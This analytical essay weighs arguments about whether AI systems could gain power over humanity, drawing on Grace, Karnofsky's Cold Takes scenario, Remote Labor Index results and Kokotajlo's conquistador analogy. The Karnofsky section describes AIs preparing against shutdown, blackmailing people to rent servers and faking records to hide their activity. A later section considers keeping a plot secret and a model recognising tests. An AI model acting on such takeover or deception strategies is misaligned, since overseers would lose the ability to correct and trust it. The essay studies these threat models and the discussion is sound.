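A company made of AI copies could grow very large and still belong to its shareholders, pay taxes and obey the courts. It takes several more steps to conclude that AI would gain power over people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, judges that superhuman AI is "probably superhumanly good at taking in information and coordinating" but doubts that it would quickly overpower humanity.

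### The argument step by step

1. AIs take in more information than people do. Measurements support this for reading and for finding facts, though models still lose track of long series of changes.
2. AIs coordinate more cheaply than people do. Operators can copy agents and give them all one goal, and a thousand agents have worked together on one proof. But agents left to organise themselves often get in each other's way, and most experiments compare AI teams with single agents instead of human organisations.
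3. Together, these abilities produce better research, strategy, trade and persuasion. This has happened in mathematics. For long-range strategy it is an assumption, and skill at persuasion may not come from reading or coordination at all.
4. Better results give the AIs control of money, computers, factories and weapons. This is also an assumption, since the results now belong to whoever runs the AIs.
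5. People can neither match the AIs nor stop them. Nobody has shown this either.

The AIs would also have to use their advantage against people, which depends on their goals as well as their abilities.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance. The chance of AI gaining power over people could be higher than that, because there are other routes. For example, a government might hand control of its army to AIs that coordinate no better than human soldiers.

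### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, as long as there were enough of them and they acted together.

He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

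Karnofsky estimates that a system built around 2036 could run as several hundred million copies, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people, and therefore about the AIs.

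Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for people trying to switch off their computers. They would pay or blackmail people to rent servers for them, or fake a company's records so that they seem to be doing their normal work. People planning a revolt usually avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they can win, so if AIs did the same, there might be little warning. He also doubts that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. If all the AIs sided with each other, only their combined strength would matter.

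But Karnofsky starts from the premise that AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and works out what would follow. If they didn't coordinate, the AIs working for different companies and governments could block one another, which would restore the balance of power. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team, which relied on people to pass ideas between its groups, was roughly one thirty-thousandth the size of the population he imagines.

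### Can AI do a remote worker's job?

Researchers can partly test whether an AI meets Karnofsky's starting point, which is being able to do any remote worker's job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

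| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports scores of about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

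Reading speed explains very little of this rise. The agents of October 2025 could already read a client's brief in seconds, far faster than any freelancer, but the best of them still failed 39 out of 40 projects. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents have particular trouble operating professional software and are too optimistic about their own work. When one project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude model and made the picture separately with an image generator.

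In the July tests, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The center reports that this improved results but doesn't say by how much. It also gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a generous budget, so part of the rise since October 2025 may come from more favorable test conditions.

A score of 41.3% is remarkable progress for one year, but it measures work rather than power. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical labour or dealing with people, so the agents never had to find a client, agree on a price or win anyone's trust. An agent that completed every project would have earned about $144,000, all of which would have gone to its operator.

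The test also compares AI with work that professionals did earlier, but freelancers today can use the same models. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours than other projects. AI therefore seems to be creating some work for freelancers as well as replacing some.

### Why humans have power over other animals

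Grace disagrees with a common argument in introductions to AI risk, which says that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would dominate people in the same way. She thinks this gets the source of human power wrong, and compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more, though he isn't cleverer than Alice, because he benefits from discoveries that people have shared and accumulated over thousands of years, and from banks and phones that let him deal with millions of strangers.

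This seems to strengthen the case that AIs would gain power over humans. If sharing knowledge and working together made humans so much more powerful than chimpanzees, AIs that did both better than humans might become far more powerful than us, even if each was only as clever as a person. Grace accepts that AIs could be in a stronger position on this view than on the usual one.

But chimpanzees have almost no shared knowledge, while people already have libraries, markets and governments. The first AIs to coordinate well would therefore have a much smaller lead over humanity than humanity has over chimpanzees. They would also have learned most of what they knew from human writing, which people can read too.

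Grace's view also means that a powerful AI would have to compete with whole societies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time. An AI somewhat better than von Neumann might speed up such a project, but it couldn't replace everyone else.

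Hundreds of millions of AIs might be able to take over the world. Grace agrees that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She writes that AIs whose combined ability was slightly greater than von Neumann's probably couldn't take over, while AIs equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Much of her disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore about how soon there would be that many AIs, and how many of them would be working for themselves.

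### Who would own what the AIs produced?

A person's power depends heavily on what other people allow them to do. A president who leaves office after losing an election is just as clever as before but can no longer command the army. Grace points out that people may not let AIs own property, vote or hold office. She expects AIs to sell their work through the economy, as most people do, instead of building up a private stock of inventions. If the money goes to their owners, the AIs gain little from being productive.

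People also control the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AIs need. AIs that seized a data centre would still need electricity and spare parts, so they would have to run the supply chain with robots or persuade people to keep running it.

Legal ownership doesn't guarantee control, though. If most companies were like Patel's automated firm, whose shareholders can't check on the AI in charge, people could own the whole economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they wanted. This could happen without any AI breaking the law or the AIs sharing a plan. The danger is more gradual than the one Karnofsky describes, and control of property offers less protection against it.

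Grace replies to arguments like this by pointing out that corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet people have mostly kept them under control. However, corporations are made of people, and an employee who learns of a crime can tell the police or refuse to help. In a company of AI copies, there might be no one willing to do either.

Being better at something also brings less power when there is little room for improvement or when rivals improve too. Grace suggests forks may already be 95% as good as they can be. In a trial, a brilliant AI prosecutor may face an equally brilliant AI defence lawyer, and then neither side gains. In contests like this, AIs would have a large advantage over people only if those people had no comparable AI.

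### People can use AI too

Grace argues that the comparison that matters is between an AI agent and a person with the best AI tools. An AI artist from 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using the image generators of late 2022.

She thinks agents would keep some advantages. An agent can consider its final goal in every small decision, and it loses no time handing work to a tool. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will compare more prices in a supermarket than someone who has to take out a calculator, but when they buy a house, both have time to use one. AI agents should therefore have their biggest lead over people with tools in fast exchanges, such as defending a network during a cyberattack, and a smaller one in large, slow decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty.

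A commenter on Grace's essay objected that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs will beat a person working with one AI, and the person will only slow things down. That may well be true of writing code. But a mayor who approves a new bridge supplies legal authority and public money, and an AI can't replace her just by being better at engineering.

People can use AI to share knowledge as well as to work faster. A software company could use it to record how its programmers fix each bug and show the fix to the next person who encounters the same one. In an online discussion among a million people, a model could show each person the few comments relevant to their concerns. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator between people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants tended to prefer its statements of their common ground to those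 written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

AI could also make negotiation cheaper. Suppose forty households share a private road that needs $20,000 of repairs, and the repairs are worth $800 to each household. If they split the cost, each pays $500 and gains $300. But if each household spends ten hours reaching an agreement and values its time at $40 an hour, the negotiation costs each household $400 and isn't worth starting.

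With AI agents, reaching an agreement might take each household one hour. The agents could ask what each household wanted, propose a way to divide the cost and draft a contract that took effect only if all forty signed. Each household would gain $260 after accounting for its time. The contract would also remove the temptation to let the neighbours pay, because nobody's road would get fixed unless everyone signed. One household could still hold out for a discount, and the agents couldn't be sure whether it was bluffing.

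Agreements between states are harder. AI might help two governments draft an arms treaty and detect violations sooner, but they would still face the problem Fearon describes, that nobody can enforce their promises.

All these uses depend on the AIs being loyal to the people they serve. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help join the other side. A government could reduce this risk by using models from several developers, giving each one a narrow job and checking the results, though these precautions would slow its work somewhat. Grace notes that distrust also puts AIs at a disadvantage, since employers may prefer a slightly worse worker they can trust.

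### Who would gain first?

Organisations with one decision-maker and good records can use AI in this way more easily than scattered individuals can. A chief executive can have a model read all the company's files tomorrow, but neighbours who object to fumes from the company's factory would first have to find each other, collect evidence and agree to share an agent. Price is a smaller obstacle, since many individuals can afford to have a model read a million tokens.

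Easier coordination may therefore help sellers before customers and employers before staff. Large, scattered groups could eventually gain more, because they lack coordination more than anything else. The forty households have 780 pairs of neighbours who might need to talk, whereas a landlord who owned the whole road could order the repairs alone.

AI developers can gain even earlier, because they use their models before anyone else can, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations in those fields have to apply for the other version of the same model, Mythos 5.2. There are good safety reasons for this, but it gives some groups abilities that others lack, and the first people to lose power because of AI may well lose it to other people rather than to AI.

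### How much coordination would a takeover need?

Weapons have made soldiers far more dangerous, but no soldier can seize a country alone. A coup needs many people to act at the same moment, and the plotters have reason to distrust each other because they are all breaking their promises to the government. AIs that turned on their owners would face the same problem unless they already shared a goal.

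They would also have to keep the plan secret. If it involved a thousand AIs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, the chance of it staying secret would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Copies of one model are more likely to all keep the secret or all reveal it. If the model was willing to join a plot, this would make the plot less likely to be exposed. But it would also give developers a better chance of discovering the plot by testing a single copy, provided the model didn't recognise the test.

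AIs may not need perfect unity to gain power over humans. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European forces that conquered large territories despite infighting.

| Conqueror | European soldiers | Conquest | Conflict with other Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | The Aztec Empire | Defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him |
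| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca Empire | Later fought a civil war against other Spaniards |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Major ports around the Indian Ocean | Took Malacca against a rival's orders |

The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo credits much of their success to diplomacy and experience of earlier conquests. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes a process that starts small, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could also take over while competing fiercely with one another, without starting out stronger than the rest of the world combined.

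Cortés also knew very little about Mexico when he landed. The Aztecs knew their own country far better and still lost, which counts against the idea that whoever has the most information wins. But Cortés learned quickly, and his opponents often misjudged what the Spaniards would do.

We can't judge from three successes how often such attempts work. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. He added that they hadn't found an empire to conquer, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell.

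Critics argue that much of the conquerors' success was due to smallpox and other European diseases. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox struck the Aztec capital only after Cortés had captured the emperor and fled the city, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Albuquerque won without a plague. His reply is weaker for Peru, where the Incas were already suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Even with those advantages, the Spaniards did not secure the region until 1572.

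The people the Spaniards attacked also had little time to learn about the invaders. Japan was far behind the Western powers in technology when American warships arrived in 1853, but it had longer to adapt. It modernised its army and industry and kept its independence. People today have had years to study AI systems before any takeover attempt, and they own the computers the systems run on, which gives them control that the Aztecs never had over Cortés.

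In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule and wanted help against it. After the Aztecs fell, the Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group could win and then find that it depended on its advisers for everything.
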